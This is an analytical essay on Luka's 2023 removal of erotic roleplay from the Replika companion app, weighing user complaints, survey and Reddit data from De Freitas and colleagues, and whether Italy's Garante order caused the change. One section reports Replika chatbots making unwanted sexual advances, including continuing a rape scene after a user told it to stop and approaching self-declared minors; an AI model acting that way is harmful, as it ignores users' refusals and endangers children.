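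Luka gave users no warning of the changes to erotic roleplay, and PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* reports that the company published nothing about them. Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's founder and chief executive, wrote on Reddit that Luka had added "safety measures and filters", but she did not explain what they blocked. Many users first heard that erotic roleplay was "dead" from the administrator of a Facebook group, according to Vice's *It's Hurting Like Hell* (2023). The filters were also inconsistent. When Vice's journalists tried the app, it mostly deflected sexual requests on a Tuesday and was more responsive the next day.

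Kuyda confirmed on 12 February that the filters were "here to stay". She argued that Luka could not keep Replika safe while giving users access to "unfiltered models". The blogger giovanh (2023) reproduces her post in *replika your money or your wife*.

Luka was changing its language models in the same period. Kuyda said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, that the company was testing an upgrade for both free and paying users. Analytics India Magazine reported that the update replaced a 0.6-billion-parameter model with a larger one of 20 billion parameters. Some of the personality changes that users noticed may therefore have come from the new model rather than the filters.

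### The users' case

Users complained that Luka had sold them sexual content and then taken it away. Kuyda told Tong, "We never promised any adult content." Luka's public relations firm said that Replika did not offer sexual interactions and never would.

The evidence favours the users' claim that Replika had offered sexual content. PC Gamer's reporter had seen advertisements in late 2022 that offered "NSFW pics" and "hot roleplay". Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told Tong that the company emphasised sexual content once it realised this could bring in subscriptions. Kuyda disputed this and said the advertisements were a brief experiment. But in May 2023 Luka told the Garante that it had put all adult content behind a paywall, which is hard to reconcile with never having offered any.

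Luka told Tong that it had 2 million users, of whom 250,000 paid. Hardy and Allnutt believed it had 10 million, a figure that may include everyone who had ever signed up. Kuyda said on the podcast that about 40% of users wanted a romantic partner.

Many users insisted that sex was not the main issue. Gizmodo's *Replika’s Companion Chat Bot Reportedly Loses the Sex and Leaves Fans Despondent* quotes a post saying that the story was about people who had found "a refuge from loneliness". Others said that the filters had spoiled ordinary conversation. A user who had been on the app for three years told Kuyda that he had to check every comment to avoid triggering a scripted reply. TheGamer reported that the parent of a non-verbal autistic girl took the app away because the girl missed her "friend" too much.

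Some users were most upset that the app still seemed to be there but now rejected them. The same long-standing user thought Luka would have done less damage by closing Replika down. In an open letter to Kuyda, another user asked why the filters blocked intimacy but still allowed talk of violence and drugs, and proposed a switch to let adults opt in to intimate conversations.

Moderators of the main Replika forum on Reddit pinned a list of support resources, including suicide hotlines, for more than a week. One man, Richard, told Insider that losing his Replika had led to "sharp depression, to the point of suicidal ideation". He also doubted that Replika had ever been safe and called it "highly addictive", according to the extracts giovanh quotes. His account supports both the complaint about Luka's abrupt change and the Garante's concern about emotionally fragile users.

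### Users who had not wanted sexual messages

Other users had been asking Luka to restrain the chatbot. In January 2023, Vice's *My AI Is Sexually Harassing Me* reported complaints that Replika had become far too sexual. One man told Vice that his chatbot had tried to act out a rape scene after he told it to stop. Vice also traced such complaints to 2021 and said some reviewers had received sexual advances after telling the app they were underage.

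The two sets of complaints are compatible, because people who wanted erotic roleplay and people who did not both lacked a reliable way to control it. The opt-in switch that users proposed would have helped both groups, provided that it worked and Luka kept children out.

### The return of the old version

On 24 March Luka let everyone who had joined before 1 February switch back to the earlier version of Replika, including its erotic roleplay. Kuyda acknowledged the abrupt change had been "incredibly hurtful" and said the only remedy was to give users "their partners back exactly the way they were". Newer users would not get the option. Luka planned, with advice from psychologists, to build a separate app for romantic relationships.

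The next day Kuyda said that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back, according to Inquirer's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*. Eligible users had had only about a day to find out about the option. Many of them had never wanted a romantic chatbot, and some may already have left, so the low figure does not show that few people cared.

Butterworth restored Lily Rose at three in the morning and was delighted. But he now worried that Luka's developers would neglect the old version.

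### What researchers measured

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues used surveys, Reddit posts and experiments to try to measure how strong and widespread the reaction was, which individual accounts cannot show.

They first surveyed 101 users recruited through four Reddit forums about Replika. Each participant rated eight relationships for support, satisfaction and closeness, including a stranger, a colleague, a favourite brand, a close friend, a close family member and Replika. Participants rated closeness by choosing from seven pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. Replika scored higher than all the others except the family member. The researchers say in their abstract that users felt closer to Replika than to their "best human friend", but participants had rated "your close friend", which is a lower standard.

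People who volunteer for a survey on a Replika forum are probably more attached to the app than most users. The researchers tried to correct for this by matching participants' demographics to those in an earlier study, but people of the same age and sex can still differ greatly in how attached they are. The survey shows that some users had very close relationships with Replika, but it doesn't show that the typical user did.

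In another survey, 120 users imagined losing Replika and six other things for good. On a 100-point scale, they expected to mourn Replika (64) more than a favourite app, brand, car, voice assistant or game character, but less than a pet (75). Kuyda helped the researchers post this survey in Replika's official forums, so these participants were also self-selected.

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Reddit forums with "replika" in their names and compared those made before 3 February 2023 with those made on or after that date.

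| Measure | 1 January to 2 February | 3 to 28 February |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 3,072 (93 a day) | 9,721 (374 a day) |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts with mental health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts containing "refund" | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The reported fivefold rise in mental health posts is arithmetically correct and unlikely to be chance. But it starts from only four posts, and the researchers found the posts by searching for expressions such as "PTSD" and "I feel alone", which can appear in many contexts. When they read 100 posts about serious mental health effects, only 34 explicitly mentioned such struggles, and 32 blamed changes in Replika. The main text does not explain how they chose those 100 posts, when the search found only 67. The figures also count posts, not people, so one distressed user could be counted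 several times.

A before-and-after comparison can show that users' mood changed in early February, but it cannot by itself show why. De Freitas and colleagues found no similar shift at the same time in 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, which makes a seasonal pattern or a routine dislike of updates an unlikely explanation. These comparisons do not separate the effect of the filters from that of other events in those weeks, such as the new language model, the press coverage and the order itself, which the Garante announced on the day the "after" period begins.

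In 60 of 100 randomly chosen posts that software had classed as sad, users linked the sadness to changes in their Replika. The study is therefore good evidence that the app change upset many people who posted on Reddit. It does not measure the effect of the order or look separately at users in Italy.

The researchers then tested cause and effect directly in an experiment. They asked 320 users of various AI companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion had turned cold and rejected them, while others read that it had stayed the same. Average mourning was 51 out of 100 for a cold companion and 8 for an unchanged one. When participants also read that they could return to the old version, mourning for the cold companion fell to 39. This suggests that Luka's reversal in March would have eased the distress but not ended it, although imagining a loss is different from living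 through one.

In a similar experiment with 302 users, an update that only improved the companion's language skills raised mourning from 14 to 21. The effect was small, but it suggests that Luka's new language model could have upset some users even without the filters.

More recently, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues analysed 111 Reddit posts by Replika users to see what data they shared with the app and what harms they experienced. Like the study of app store reviews by Namvarpour and colleagues, this study identifies kinds of harm but does not measure how common they are.

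### Whether the order caused the removal

De Freitas and colleagues write that Luka removed erotic roleplay "in response" to the order. They cite Tong's report for the removal, but Kuyda told Tong that the decision had nothing to do with the Italian ban or with pressure from investors, and that she wanted to set safety and ethical standards. According to The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings*, she also said that work on the filters had begun long before the order.

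The timing is the main reason to doubt her. Vice reported that users began noticing the change "shortly after" the Garante's announcement on 3 February. Luka also had a motive to act beyond Italy, since other European regulators could have taken up the same complaints.

In its letter of 31 March 2023 asking the Garante to lift the order, Luka listed measures that included restricting sexual conversations to users active at 1 February. Luka had introduced this restriction a week earlier, when it gave erotic roleplay back to existing users. The restriction does not explain why Luka had removed erotic roleplay from everyone in February, so the letter is weaker evidence that the order caused the removal than it seems.

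Luka's letter to the Garante of 3 March is more revealing. Erotic roleplay was then unavailable worldwide, and if Luka had removed it to satisfy the regulator, it had good reason to say so. But in the Garante's summary, Luka mentioned only general work on moderating inappropriate content. The summary may be incomplete, but it fits Kuyda's account better.

Neither Kuyda's denial nor the March letters are strong evidence of motive, because Luka wanted users and investors to believe that it had acted on principle, and it wanted the Garante to see it as cooperative.

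The order's narrow terms also make a direct link less likely. Luka had already complied by blocking Replika in Italy, so it didn't need to remove sexual content for Americans to satisfy the order. At most, Luka could have been trying to improve its chances of reopening in Italy or to avoid similar action elsewhere.

The cut-off of 1 February is one day before the Garante's president signed the order. Luka may have dated the change to before the order, but it could equally have chosen the first of the month for convenience.

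There are some signs that Luka planned the restrictions before the order. According to giovanh, Luka started filtering conversations in January. When users worried late that month about possible limits on romantic relationships, Kuyda assured them that "we're not taking anything away!" But giovanh never used Replika and gives no dated post from a user whose chatbot refused erotic roleplay in January. In the Reddit data, only three posts before 3 February mentioned refunds, so a widespread removal of erotic roleplay in January is unlikely, though the data don't rule out a change on 1 or 2 February.

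Kuyda posted on Reddit about the new filters at around the same time. Vice wrote that she had done so six days before its article, which appeared shortly after the journalists' test on Wednesday 8 February, so her post dates from between about 2 and 4 February. If she posted it on 2 February, she announced the filters before the Garante made the order public, though Luka may already have received the order.

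The removal may have had other causes. In *Replika*, Mozilla's reviewers attribute it to complaints about aggressive chatbots. The Washington Post, in a passage quoted on the blog Whereof One Can Speak, reported that the update came amid such complaints. These complaints probably peaked in app store reviews in December 2022, which would have given Luka a reason to act before the Garante did. Tong points out that many large investors avoid anything connected with pornography, although Kuyda denied that this played a part.

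Luka was most likely already planning tighter filters, and the order may have led it to introduce them sooner or make them stricter. The evidence does not establish that the order caused the removal, but Kuyda's claim that it played no part is also unproven. Even if the order contributed, Luka chose to apply the change worldwide and without notice.

Luka's internal records could settle the question, since they should show when the company decided to block erotic roleplay, switched on the filters and received the order. Without them, researchers could search the archived Reddit posts day by day for the first reports of refusals. A wave of reports on 1 February would rule out the order as the trigger, but one that began on 3 February would fit both a reaction to the order and a change that Luka had already scheduled.
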